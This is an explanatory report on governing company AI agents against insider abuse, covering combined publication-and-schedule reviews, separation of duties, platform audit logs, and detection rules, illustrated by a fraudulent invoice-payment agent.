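The register also has to match the agents that are running. The agencies advise comparing the two periodically and denying access to any unregistered agent. Microsoft requires each agent identity in Entra to have a sponsor, a person or group who understands what the agent is for and decides whether the company still needs it. A sponsor doesn't need technical administrative rights. Microsoft advises arranging a successor when a sponsor moves or leaves, so that the agent isn't left without one. Ping Identity's *Agent Governance*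 describes a comparable role called a custodian.

Permission reviews can catch agents that are still in use but no longer need all their permissions. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends continuous automated checks, immediate alerts when someone changes an agent's permissions, and periodic reviews by people. The mistakes it lists include reviewing permissions only once a year and reviewing every agent equally often. The invoice agent might need monthly reviews, while an agent that answers questions about the canteen menu could need them much less often.

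The automated checks compare the permissions an agent has with those it has used. If the invoice agent hasn't approved a payment in three months, its permission to approve payments is a good candidate for removal. A person still has to review the result, because some unused permissions are needed for upcoming work. The checks also miss abuse of permissions that are used regularly. If an agent approves false invoices every week, the comparison would give no reason to remove its permission.

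When someone leaves or changes jobs, the company should check four things before treating the account closure as complete:

- agents the person owns or can edit
- schedules and triggers the person set up
- access tokens the person created or could have copied
- connections that use the person's account, including those in other people's agents

When an employee leaves, it is easy to miss agents that use the employee's account but belong to someone else. Suppose a finance director let a colleague's invoice agent, which serves 400 people, use the director's account. A search for agents the director owns won't find it. Closing the account might also break the agent for everyone who uses it, and whoever repairs it may be tempted to connect another powerful account as a quick fix. It is better to switch the agent, before the director leaves, to an account that has only the access it needs.

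## Reviewing publication and persistence together

A company can check every agent before publication and every schedule before it starts, and still approve a dangerous agent if different people do the two checks. Each may approve a change that looks harmless by itself, while nobody examines the agent that results from both. In a combined review, the company considers an agent's authority, audience and persistence in one decision, and repeats the review when any of them changes.

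### How two sound approvals produce a bad agent

Suppose the finance analyst has corrected the worst faults of the invoice agent. It now looks up invoices using each person's own account, so the 400 staff see only the invoices they already had access to, and it cannot approve payments. Staff can also tell it that goods have arrived, and it adds the invoice to the analyst's list of deliveries.

In March, the analyst asks to share the agent with all 400 staff. The reviewer approves the request after finding that the agent shows staff nothing new and that adding a line to a list doesn't move money. Each afternoon the analyst reads the list, checks anything odd and releases the payments.

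By June the analyst is tired of this job and schedules a nightly run in which the agent pays every invoice on the list. The run uses the analyst's account and requires no confirmation, since nobody is there to give it. A finance manager reviews the schedule and approves it because the analyst already releases these payments every day, so the change seems only to save time.

Now any of the 400 staff can have an invoice paid by reporting that the goods have arrived. A clerk with a friend at a supplier could get a false invoice paid overnight. The March reviewer couldn't have foreseen the nightly run, and the finance manager thought of the list as the analyst's own work.

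The opposite order leads to the same agent. In March, the analyst builds a private agent that pays the invoices on the list each night. Only the analyst can add to the list, after checking with the warehouse, so the finance manager finds little to object to and approves the nightly run. In June, the analyst shares the agent so that staff can ask about their invoices and report deliveries themselves. The publication reviewer asks it a few questions, sees a tool that adds lines to a list, and approves. The nightly run isn't part of the June request because the finance manager already approved it in March.

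An insider who wanted this result could deliberately ask for it in two parts. Both requests would be truthful, and the insider could later point to two approvals.

A careful reviewer in June might look beyond the request and spot the problem. But a company can't count on reviewers to do a combined review on their own initiative, especially where adding a schedule doesn't trigger a review.

### A procedure based on four facts

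The following procedure combines controls that vendors and standards bodies describe separately. None of these organizations appears to have published the whole procedure.

1. Software or an administrator records four facts about the agent from its live settings, without relying on the builder's description.
   - **Authority:** the account each tool uses, and what that account can do through the tool.
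   - **Audience:** everyone who can run or edit the agent, and everyone whose messages, files or list entries it acts on.
   - **Writes without confirmation:** every change the agent can make without asking. A confirmation prompt counts only if the person answering it could take the same action with their own account.
   - **Unattended triggers:** every schedule, event or outside program that can start the agent, including schedules that its users have set.
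2. The company uses the combination to decide who must approve the agent.
3. The approvers examine the whole agent, even if the builder has asked for only one change. They write down the worst thing it could do, then approve or reject it.
4. The company stores the approved version, the four facts and an expiry date.
5. Software compares the live agent with that record. If any of the four facts has changed, the approval lapses, and the agent goes back to its approved version until someone has reviewed the new one.

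The decision in step 2 can fit in a small table. "High-impact" actions are ones that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. Glean's *Set up and manage independent agents* has a good starting list: destructive operations, permission changes, bulk updates and messages to people outside the company. A finance department would add payments.

| Combination (use the first row that fits) | Who must approve | Approval expires after |
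| --- | --- | --- |
| A high-impact action without confirmation, together with an unattended trigger or excess authority | Two people other than the builder: the affected system's owner and someone outside the builder's team | 90 days |
| Any other write without confirmation, any other excess authority, or an audience beyond the builder's team | One person other than the builder | Six months |
| Anything else | Nobody; software records the four facts | One year |

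The expiry periods are judgements, and a company could reasonably choose others. Here is how the table treats several versions of the invoice agent:

| Version | Authority | Audience | Writes without confirmation | Unattended triggers | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private, answers questions | Analyst's | Analyst | None | None | Recorded only |
| Shared, looks up unpaid invoices | Service account's | 400 staff | None | None | One approver |
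| Shared, also lists deliveries | Each user's for invoices, analyst's for the list | 400 staff | Adding to the list | None | One approver |
| Private, pays at night | Analyst's | Analyst | Payments | Nightly | Two approvers |
| Shared, pays at night | Analyst's for payments | 400 staff | Payments and adding to the list | Nightly | Two approvers, who should refuse |
| Shared, pays on request | Analyst's | 400 staff | Payments, because the staff's own confirmations don't count | None | Two approvers, who should refuse |

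In both stories, the June request now goes to two people who see the nightly payments and the 400 staff together. If the analyst starts with the private agent, the approvers may accept it because only the analyst can add to the list. If the analyst then shares the agent, the approval lapses because the audience has changed.

The procedure also covers the payments manager's private agent, which a publication review would miss. This agent pays invoices unattended, so it needs two approvers. If it paid an invoice only when the manager started it and confirmed the payment, it would need no approver, because it would add little to what the manager can do by hand. The finance system would still have to require a second signature on large payments.

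Some changes happen outside the agent, such as when the analyst is promoted or a group in the agent's audience grows from six people to 60, so the software also has to check what each account can do and how many people are in each group. If a platform can't provide that information, the expiry date at least limits how long the change goes unnoticed.

The builder may also reword the instructions without changing any of the four facts. If the agent needed two approvers, one of them should read the new wording before it goes live, because the agent may act on it before anyone sees the output. For other agents, a company could rely on the platform's ordinary checks on new versions.

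### Clark and Wilson's rule for companies

David Clark and David Wilson made a similar argument about ordinary business software in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military computer security concentrated on keeping secrets, but they argued that companies cared more about preventing fraud and error and so needed different rules.

One of their examples was a purchase, in which someone authorises the order, someone records that the goods have arrived, someone records the invoice, and someone authorises the payment. If different people take these steps, the records should match what happened unless the people conspire. A person who can take all four steps can pay a company that doesn't exist for goods that never arrive. The invoice agent's nightly run merges the second and fourth steps, since reporting a delivery now releases the payment.

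Clark and Wilson proposed that a computer system keep a list of which user may run which program on which data. Someone has to check that the list as a whole keeps duties separate, so a permission that looks harmless on its own can fail because of another permission on the list. Clark and Wilson also barred anyone who certifies a program from running it, which is stricter than requiring that someone other than the builder approve it.

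The paper attracted attention quickly. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records a meeting held that October in response. One of the sponsors was part of the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called.

Nash and Poland did not fully accept Clark and Wilson's rules. They examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it failed the rules even though it followed a sensible policy that included separation of duties. They also described "dynamic" separation of duty, in which a person's permissions depend on their earlier actions. An employee might enter some invoices and release payment for others, but never do both for the same invoice. This approach suits agent reviews in a small company, where the people qualified to approve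 agents probably build some too, because it lets them approve one another's agents but not their own.

### What current standards require

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes separation of duties, which requires organisations to identify the duties that different people should perform and set access rights to match. NIST warns that violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider those systems together. This supports reviewing an agent's connections, audience and triggers in one place, since each may look acceptable in the system that controls it.

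Another control in the catalogue, which deals with something very close to excess authority, calls for organisations to prevent software they select from running with higher privileges than its users have. A separate control calls for periodic reviews of whether people still need their privileges, and NIST leaves the frequency to each organisation.

Most of the remaining steps come from the rules on change control. Under CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation decides which kinds of change need control, considers how each proposed change would affect security before approving it, and records its decisions. The four facts offer one way to decide which changes to an agent need control.

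*CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* covers "dual authorization", which requires two people to approve and carry out certain changes. Both need enough skill to judge whether a change is correct, so approval from someone who doesn't understand agents wouldn't meet the standard. SPARTA's *CM-3(4)*, which applies NIST's controls to spacecraft, gives the example of an engineer who proposes a patch to flight software. Another official must approve the patch's effect on security before anyone prepares it for upload.

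NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general and is still adapting them to agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned guidance for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 to comply with an executive order on government terminology. The only draft overlay on the project's page is a January outline for predictive AI, so companies don't yet have a finished set of NIST controls for agents.

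In advice specifically about agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend deploying an agent in phases, giving it more access and independence at each phase, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand or reduce its scope. Access and independence grow together, so each phase is a natural point for a combined review. For example, six accountants might use the invoice agent to look up invoices in the first phase, and the agent might prepare payments for someone to release in a later one.

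The agencies also recommend classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. They say a person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, in advance. Other recommendations would help tie an approval to one exact version of the agent. Operators should use cryptographic checks to detect changes to an agent's task or limits, and should compare its current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts.

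The agencies are stricter than the decision table in one respect. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so they would presumably not let an agent make nightly payments at all. That is a sound default, but OpenAI suggests that customers use agents for procurement and approval requests, so some companies will want agents that the agencies would reject. For those agents, requiring two approvers and a 90-day limit is better than having no rule. A cautious company can still refuse everything in the table's top row.

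### Glean's two gates

Glean already has a partial version of combined review. It tells customers to confirm two gates for scheduled agents that can make changes. At the first, an administrator chooses which write tools may run without confirmation. At the second, a moderator checks the agent's inputs, tools and triggers before publishing it, and can limit who may subscribe. Glean suggests opening subscriptions first to moderators or a small pilot group.

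A moderator who follows this advice considers the agent's audience, writes and triggers together. The moderator also knows whose authority the agent uses, because each scheduled run has only the subscriber's own rights. In principle, the review therefore covers all four facts.

The controls don't always let administrators review publication and persistence together. The administrator gate applies to tools rather than agents. If an administrator makes a payment tool eligible to run without confirmation for one carefully designed agent, other builders who can use the tool may turn off confirmation in their own agents. To review the combination, an administrator has to look at each agent separately.

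Whether an agent in Glean needs a moderator's approval depends mainly on who it is shared with. None of the approval settings depends on whether the agent has a schedule, and Glean exempts private agents from its publishing rules for ordinary members. A payments manager who can create and schedule agents could therefore run a private agent every night without involving a moderator.

Glean has a separate permission for scheduling. It is off by default, and administrators can grant it to everyone or only to chosen people and groups. This helps control who can set schedules in general, but nobody has to approve a schedule for a particular agent. Some users can add schedules later, so the moderator may have approved an agent before its riskiest schedule existed.

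A Glean customer could come fairly close to the full procedure with existing settings. It could require approval for every shared agent, give the Agent Creator role (which bypasses approval) to very few people, and let only trained staff set schedules. Administrators could keep high-impact tools out of unconfirmed runs, which would also limit private agents. The company would have to track expiry dates itself, since Glean doesn't describe approvals that expire.

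Glean's advice for independent agents, which have their own identities, is more complete. It tells customers to record what starts an agent, which accounts it uses, who can use it and which write actions need approval before they publish it. Glean says an administrator must also register the agent's service credential and decide who may attach it to an agent. It recommends another review whenever the agent's tools, credentials, triggers or sources of information change. A change of audience isn't on that list, although Glean advises customers to keep track of such changes. The feature is still in beta, and much of this is a checklist that a busy team could skip.

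### What OpenAI and Microsoft would need to add

In ChatGPT, the owner sets a workspace agent's audience and schedule separately, with no built-in second review. To match the procedure, OpenAI would need to let administrators require approval for particular combinations, such as a schedule with an agent-owned connection. ChatGPT would also need to cancel the approval when someone adds a trigger or widens the audience.

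Enterprise customers could build some of this themselves. OpenAI gives administrators access to every agent's full configuration and a log of every change, including new or edited triggers. A program could compare each agent with its approved record and unpublish any agent that differs. The log usually takes up to half an hour to show a change, so an agent might complete a run before the program detected the change. Private agents aren't published, so the program would have to alert an administrator, who could delete the agent.

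OpenAI's team tasks need this kind of review even more, because a team task can combine a schedule, instructions that several people edit, and a connection shared by the whole team. According to OpenAI, a workspace administrator sets up the connections, and the team's owner can then enable them for the team. The administrator may approve a Slack connection expecting it to carry a weekly project update, but have no part in deciding what the team later posts through it.

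Microsoft's approval workflow shows an administrator much of the information the procedure requires. To match the procedure, a customer would at least have to turn on approval for updates too, and find out whether changes to sharing and schedules count as updates. If those changes don't count, both invoice agent scenarios could still happen.

*Control 1.1*, a guide to Microsoft's controls for financial firms, adds levels of review. Personal agents need no approval, team agents need a manager's approval, and enterprise agents need a governance committee, a legal review and quarterly recertification. The guide calls personal agents low-risk because they involve no customer data. But a personal agent could pay suppliers every night, so a firm using these levels should also check what the agent can do unattended.

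Gumloop automatically rechecks all of an agent's triggers after one kind of audience change, a move to another team. It keeps the triggers whose creators still have access and removes those that belong to people outside the new team. This check doesn't determine whether a schedule that was safe for six accountants is still safe for a team of 60.

### How many hours it would take

A hypothetical company has 300 agents, of which 210 need no approver, 75 need one and 15 need two. A review with one approver takes half an hour, and a review with two takes each approver an hour and a half.

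Suppose also that one of the four facts changes once a year for each agent with one approver, and twice a year for each agent with two approvers. The company reviews these changes in addition to the regular renewals. One approver spends ten minutes a month checking new wording in each of the 15 riskiest agents.

| Type of review | Agents | Reviews per agent each year | Staff hours per review | Hours per year |
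| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded only | 210 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One approver | 75 | 3 | 0.5 | 112.5 |
| Two approvers | 15 | 6 | 3 | 270 |
| Wording checks on the riskiest agents | 15 | 12 | About 0.17 | 30 |
| Total | 300 | | | 412.5 |

The total is about eight hours a week, or a little under a quarter of one full-time job. The 15 riskiest agents account for nearly three-quarters of it. If 60 agents needed two approvers and 75 still needed one, the total would rise to about 1,310 hours a year. Giving all 300 agents the strictest review would take 6,000 hours a year, which is more than three full-time jobs.

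These numbers depend on the assumptions, especially the share of agents in the top row. A company can estimate that share by listing agents that have both a trigger and a write tool that needs no confirmation. It can also reduce the share. If the analyst has the agent prepare payments for a person to release in the morning, the agent no longer pays anyone unattended and needs only one approver, which gives builders who want a faster decision a reason to choose the safer design.

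The estimate leaves out building the software that records and compares the four facts. On a platform that doesn't expose its settings to other programs, someone would have to collect the facts by hand, which could easily take longer than the reviews.

### Approvers who don't look

A busy approver may click "approve" without reading anything. Research on code review, in which programmers check one another's changes, suggests that this matters. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (2014), Shane McIntosh and colleagues measured how much of the code in three open-source projects was reviewed. They also looked for signs of weak participation, such as self-approved changes and changes that reviewers approved hastily or without discussion.

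The study estimated that software components with low review coverage could have up to two extra defects after release, while those with low review participation could have up to five. The results are correlational, and ordinary defects differ from deliberate abuse. Even so, a company that counts only how many agents have an approval would be measuring coverage, the less informative of the two.

Periodic reviews of staff access have similar problems. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Pooya Jaferian, Hootan Rashtian and Konstantin Beznosov interviewed people involved in these reviews, who described difficulties with scale, technical complexity and human error. The researchers then designed a clearer screen for reviewers and compared it with two commercial systems. People worked more efficiently with the new screen in five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one and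 less accurate in another. Clearer screens may therefore speed up reviews more than they reduce mistakes.

Companies may well repeat these problems with agents. Ping Identity, for example, sells a product that certifies agents' access and runs approval workflows for them, as it does for human accounts. This is convenient for companies that already have such a process, but if managers approve long lists of staff permissions without reading them, adding agents to the lists won't help.

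The procedure reduces this risk by sending only 90 of the 300 agents to a person. Approvers must also write down the worst thing an agent could do, which makes it harder to approve one without looking. For the shared invoice agent, an honest approver would have to write that any of 400 staff could have a false invoice paid overnight, and would then find it difficult to approve the agent.

A company can also test its approvers by occasionally submitting a harmless dummy agent with a combination of publication and persistence that they should reject. If they approve four out of ten, the company learns that they are missing combinations they should catch, which its approval records could not have shown. The company should use the results to improve the process rather than to punish approvers, because approvers who fear punishment may reject everything.

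As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether combined review reduces insider abuse on agent platforms. The case for it rests on the reasoning behind the invoice example and on long use of similar controls elsewhere. A company could gather some evidence by giving the same dummy agents to two groups of reviewers. One group would see separate requests for sharing and scheduling, and the other would see all four facts together.

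### Builders and approvers who work together

A second approver doesn't help if they are colluding with the insider. NIST acknowledges this limit when it describes separation of duties as reducing the risk of abuse "without collusion". Clark and Wilson also accepted it, but thought the method had still worked well against fraud. They suggested choosing the people for a task at random so that conspirators could succeed only by luck. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* similarly advises organisations to consider rotating the people who give dual authorisation.

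Suppose the owner of the finance system is helping the analyst, and the company picks the other approver at random from ten people outside the analyst's team. If one of those ten is also an accomplice, the analyst has a 10% chance of getting that person. But if the analyst can withdraw the request and try again, with a new random choice each time, the chance of success within three attempts is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). A resubmitted agent should therefore go back to the same approvers, who should be able to see every earlier version.

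A randomly chosen approver from outside the team may not understand the finance system, so it helps to have the finance system's owner as the other approver. Random choice adds little protection at a small company with only two or three qualified people. Such a company could instead have an outside auditor examine a few approvals each quarter, and look for pairs of employees who keep approving each other's agents.

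Even without these measures, requiring a second approver makes abuse harder. The insider has to recruit someone, who may refuse or report the attempt, and both names go on the record. An approver who can also change the approval rules is a more serious problem, because that person may not need an accomplice.

### Staff who avoid the review

If approval takes three weeks, some employees will connect an unapproved AI tool to their work accounts instead. The company would then have less control, because it might not know the agent exists. Convenience was a more common motive than money in the deliberate misuse that Verizon studied, and most employees who want an agent to send a weekly report mean no harm.

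The best reply is to keep the approved route quick. In the invented company, 210 of the 300 agents never wait for a reviewer, and a half-hour review can be finished within a day or two. If an agent's new approval is late, its last approved version can keep running until that approval expires. The company shouldn't approve requests automatically after a deadline, because an insider could submit one while the approvers are on holiday.

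Companies can also limit which systems unapproved tools can reach. Many business systems let administrators decide which outside applications may connect, so an employee could sign up for another agent service but not connect it to the finance database. Employees can still leak invoices by copying them out by hand, but the outside tool can't approve payments without access to the company's system.

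Some staff will resent even a quick review, especially if they have built useful agents for months without one. A company could start with the top row of the decision table, which in the invented company affects only 15 agents, and add the next row once it knows how long the reviews take.

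## Detecting abuse and stopping it

Some harmful agents will get past a careful review, and others will never reach a reviewer. The company then depends on its logs to notice the abuse and work out who was responsible.

### What a log has to contain

Suppose the company let the shared invoice agent pay suppliers at night after all. On Monday, someone in finance finds that it paid a false invoice at two in the morning. The finance system logged only that the analyst's account released the payment, but the analyst was asleep at the time. To find out what happened, an investigator must answer five questions.

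| Question | Answer in this case | What the investigator can't tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who changed the agent? | On Friday, a colleague with edit rights removed an instruction to skip new suppliers | That the colleague was involved |
| Who or what started the run? | The nightly schedule, which the analyst set up in June | Whether anyone was present |
| Whose account acted? | The analyst's | Why the finance system allowed the payment |
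| Which version ran? | The one the colleague published on Friday evening | Whether Friday's edit could have affected this payment |
| What did the agent do? | It read a clerk's report that the goods had arrived, then paid the invoice | That the clerk made the report |

The colleague and the clerk may have planned this together, or one of them may have made an honest mistake. The analyst's only fault may be lending out an account, but the analyst's name is the only one in the finance system's log. The same log would also help a guilty analyst, who could say that any of the 400 staff might have caused the payment. If the agent had used a service account, the log would contain no person's name.

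Running the agent under each user's own account helps, but the connected system's log can still point to the wrong person. If an editor's hidden instruction made the agent delete a record, that log would show the name of whoever was using the agent. An investigator therefore needs the platform's log as well. The two logs are easiest to match if both record the same identifier for each run. Otherwise the investigator has to compare times, which gets difficult when an agent handles hundreds of requests an hour.

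According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell people's actions from agents' actions. Some platforms label automated work. Dust, a platform for building company agents, records whether an action was AI-driven or came directly from a user, and logs each time a trigger starts a run. In the workspace software Notion, the audit log lists an "admin bot" as the actor when someone uses an administrator's token. This label separates automated work from manual work, but the company still has to find out who controls the bot.

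CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* points out that a company that doesn't log prompts may never learn how an agent leaked data, or whether the agent was malfunctioning or following malicious instructions. But prompts also contain salaries, medical details and other information staff would not want a security team to browse, so a company that keeps them should limit who can read them.

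### What the platforms record

For ChatGPT workspace agents, OpenAI logs these types of event:

- changes in an agent's lifecycle
- runs that start, finish or fail
- messages the agent writes
- calls to connected apps, both when the agent requests them and when they finish
- "connector OAuth resolution", presumably the step in which ChatGPT finds the stored sign-in to use
- use of skills
- triggers that someone creates, updates or deletes
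- reading, writing and deletion of memory

OpenAI states that 99% of events appear in the log within 30 minutes. Nobody can alter the log files once OpenAI has written them. The same event may arrive more than once, so a program that counts payments must use event numbers to remove duplicates, or it may report a burst that never happened.

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* also describes an interface for looking up the current state. An investigator who used only this interface on Monday would see the invoice agent's current instructions, but would need the event log to learn that they had changed on Friday. Some of the evidence is in other logs. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, lists separate OpenAI logs for agents, conversations, connected apps and changes to user roles.

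Microsoft logs when someone creates, shares or publishes a Copilot Studio agent, changes its sign-in settings, or edits a component such as a topic or skill. The log entries can include the user, the agent and details of the change. Microsoft lists no event specifically for schedules, so a new schedule may show up only as a change to a component, if at all. The documented fields don't include a version number, so an investigator may have to use publication times to work out which version ran.

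When someone talks to a Copilot Studio agent, the audit log holds an identifier for the transcript but not the text. Microsoft stores the text separately, and a company can set a retention policy of zero days so that it isn't kept. Microsoft also excludes some channels from this logging but doesn't name them on the same page.

Logs do not always contain the events that their documentation lists. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test in which researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched for the events Microsoft had documented. Four types were missing, covering changes to sign-in, sharing, publication and the agent's own activity logging. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In later tests, the events for sign-in and activity logging were again missing some or all of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft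 told Datadog that it could not reproduce the problem.

Datadog sells log monitoring, but any customer can repeat its test by changing a harmless agent and checking whether the event is logged. Datadog also notes that Microsoft records conversations only for users who have signed in. An agent without sign-in, like the help-desk agent in Microsoft's example, therefore leaves no such record of who used it.

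Events can also go missing between Microsoft's log and the security team's tools. SANS, a security training organisation, warns in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) that audit data from Copilot and Power Platform, the system behind Copilot Studio, disappears silently if one subscription lapses. Repeating the harmless test every month would also reveal this loss.

Vendors keep audit records for different lengths of time. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* gives a limit of 180 days for Microsoft's audit data, or 365 with a more expensive licence. In Topedia's tests, Microsoft logged administrators' actions only for Copilot Studio agents, so an investigator may find no record of what administrators did to agents built with other Microsoft tools. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform* describes a connector that copies OpenAI's logs to a company's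 own database but can fetch only the last 30 days. If someone changed the invoice agent's instructions in March and nobody noticed until June, a company that started copying the logs in June would not get the record of the change.

### How many companies can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. Eighty-four per cent said they had visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

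Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, identifies Illumio as the publisher and says the respondents came from ten markets. Illumio sells products that restrict which systems can reach one another, so it benefits from the conclusion that companies should limit what agents can reach. The drop from 84% to 49% is still informative because the same people answered both questions. A security chief may believe the company can see its agents but still struggle to trace one payment. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, reports a similar finding from Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor.

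The 70% figure includes any company that has handed over even one minor task, so it doesn't measure the share of decisions that agents make alone. *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*, from the IT auditors' professional association ISACA, comes closer to measuring everyday practice. In that poll, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions before they happen, 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people step in only after an alert, and 20% didn't know. For companies in the last two groups, logs and alerts may be the main way of finding out that an agent has done something wrong.

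### Looking for risky settings

A configuration check examines an agent's settings, so it can find a dangerous agent before anyone uses it. Microsoft offers 17 ready-made "hunting queries" (searches that security staff run over stored data) that cover ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio agents.

| Misconfiguration | Names of Microsoft's queries |
| --- | --- |
| Shared with the whole organisation or broad groups | Organization or Multitenant Shared |
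| No sign-in required | No Authentication Required |
| Risky web requests | HTTP Requests to connector endpoints; HTTP Requests to nonHTTPS endpoints; HTTP Requests to nonstandard ports |
| Able to leak data by email | Sending email to AI-controlled input values; Sending email to external mailboxes |
| Dormant agents, actions or connections | Published Dormant (30d); Unpublished Unmodified (30d); Unused Actions; Dormant Author Authentication Connection |
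| Builder credentials | Published Agents with Author Authentication; MCP Tool with Maker Credentials |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | Hardcoded Credentials in Topics or Actions |
| MCP tools that nobody maintains or reviews | MCP Tool Configured |
| No instructions for an agent whose model chooses its own steps | Published Generative Orchestration without Instructions |
| No active owner | Orphaned Agents with Disabled Owners |

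When the suspect is an insider, a password or key written into an agent needs urgent attention. Anyone who can read the agent's definition may be able to copy the credential, and closing that person's account doesn't stop it from working.

Most matches will be innocent. For example, the query for MCP tools finds every agent that has one. The lists are more useful in combination, because an agent that appears under both broad sharing and builder credentials lets many people act through its builder's account. A security team with little time could start with those agents.

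None of the ten misconfigurations concerns schedules. The payments manager's private agent, which approves false invoices every night, might match only the two queries about MCP tools, or none if it reached the finance system through an ordinary connector. Settings also reveal little about intent, since a well-configured, narrowly shared agent can still have instructions to pay the wrong supplier.

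### Watching what agents do

A behavioural check looks at actions, so it can find abuse by an agent whose settings look harmless. Its drawback is that the agent has to do something first. For scheduled agents, Glean suggests alerts when:

- someone creates, edits or deletes a subscription
- agents make an unexpected burst of changes in the background, or call tools unusually often
- policies refuse many more requests than usual
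- runs depart from their normal pattern

A rise in refused requests is a useful early sign, because it may mean that someone is testing what an agent will do. Glean's list doesn't include edits to an agent's instructions or tools, although subscriptions probably continue after such edits. Customers would benefit from adding an alert for these edits.

Glean's last alert requires a normal pattern, which a new agent doesn't have. After five years, a company knows that its finance analyst usually pays about 40 invoices a day during office hours. If an agent published yesterday pays 200 on its first night, that may be what its builder designed it to do. The company could take a month to record the agent's normal activity, but this would give a malicious builder a month without effective monitoring. And if the agent paid one false invoice every Friday from the start, the software would treat those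 payments as normal.

An established account can hide abuse as well. CyberScoop notes that downloads from SharePoint may not stand out to defenders, particularly if the person regularly downloads sensitive files for work. Payments the invoice agent makes through the analyst's account would blend in with the analyst's own.

A new agent has little history, so it is better to compare its actions with those of similar agents or with the purpose its approvers wrote down. If the approvers expected about 30 payments a night, the company can set an alert at 40 on the first day.

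### A rule for sudden changes

Between checking settings and watching actions, a company can watch for changes. The following rule uses the same four facts as the combined review. Each time someone changes an agent, software looks at the previous seven days and asks whether anyone has:

- given the agent a more powerful account or a new tool that can change data
- let more people run it, edit it or supply information it acts on
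- turned off confirmation for an action that changes something
- added a schedule or another unattended trigger

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the security team gets an alert. The rule excludes changes that make an agent safer, such as removing users. It also excludes an agent's first day, because builders often connect, share and schedule a new agent in one afternoon, so nearly every new agent would trigger an alert. Configuration checks have to cover that day instead.

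The rule would miss the invoice agent whose builder shared it in March and scheduled it in June. Finding that combination would require comparing the agent with its last approved version. The rule is most useful against an outsider who has just taken over a builder's account or an employee who has just resigned, since both may be in a hurry.

Even a good rule produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose staff make 2,000 changes to agents each month and one of them is abusive. The rule catches 90% of abusive changes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

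- real cases caught per month: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- false alarms per month: 1,999 × 0.02 ≈ 40

If one change in 2,000 is abusive, a detector that catches 90% of abusive changes and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones will raise about 40 false alarms for each real case. There are so many because the 2% error rate applies to 1,999 legitimate changes for every abusive one. The detector will also miss one real case in ten.

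A narrower rule could also require the agent to have a high-impact tool, such as one that makes payments. Suppose this version catches 60% of abusive changes and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, the two rules compare as follows over a year with 12 abusive changes:

| | Original rule | Narrower rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive changes caught | 10.8 | 7.2 |
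| Abusive changes missed | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| False alarms | 480 | 48 |
| False alarms per case caught | 44 | 7 |
| Hours spent on alerts | 164 | 18 |

The narrower rule saves about 145 hours a year but misses 3.6 more cases, or one for every 40 hours saved. It would miss agents that only read data, including one that shows customer lists or salaries to people who shouldn't see them. Forty hours of work costs far less than Ponemon's average of $742,000 for a malicious incident, so on these figures the original rule looks better.

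But that assumes people check the 44th false alarm as carefully as the first, which is doubtful. One abusive change a month is also probably far more than most companies see. With one a year, the original rule would still produce 480 false alarms a year, or on average more than 500 for each case it caught.

A company could reasonably use both rules. The original rule might only send a short message to the owner of the affected system, who can often recognise a harmless change at once. The narrower rule would alert a security analyst.

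### Whether an alert arrives in time

An insider with an agent may finish before an alert arrives. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes simulations in which researchers used Anthropic's desktop agent to gather company data and prepare or transfer it. The simulations took between 10 and 24 minutes. CyberScoop reports a range of 10 to 30 minutes and says the tests exploited no software flaw. Alex Desmond of DTEX told CyberScoop that six months earlier, this kind of activity had taken a couple of hours.

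DTEX has a commercial interest, since its advisory recommends DTEX software. The advisory describes only two of the simulations in detail, and both involved an agent on one person's computer rather than one shared across a company. The timings are therefore a rough guide, but they are plausible for collecting files and sending them somewhere.

At that speed, a theft could be over before the first event reached OpenAI's log, since OpenAI gives 30 minutes as the upper limit for almost all events to appear. Someone then has to read the alert and act on it. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response take an average of 15 hours, based on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix.

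Whether 15 hours is too slow depends on the abuse. If an agent pays one false invoice each night, the company can stop it before the second payment, but an agent that runs every hour would have run about 15 times by then. If an agent emails the customer list to a competitor even once, detecting it afterward doesn't undo the disclosure.

For actions that are hard to reverse, the company needs a control that works before the action happens. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) reports that Microsoft Defender can inspect each tool call a Copilot Studio agent makes and block suspicious ones before they run. The default rule only records what it finds, so Scalzi suggests adding a rule that blocks suspicious calls. Customers may need an additional licence.

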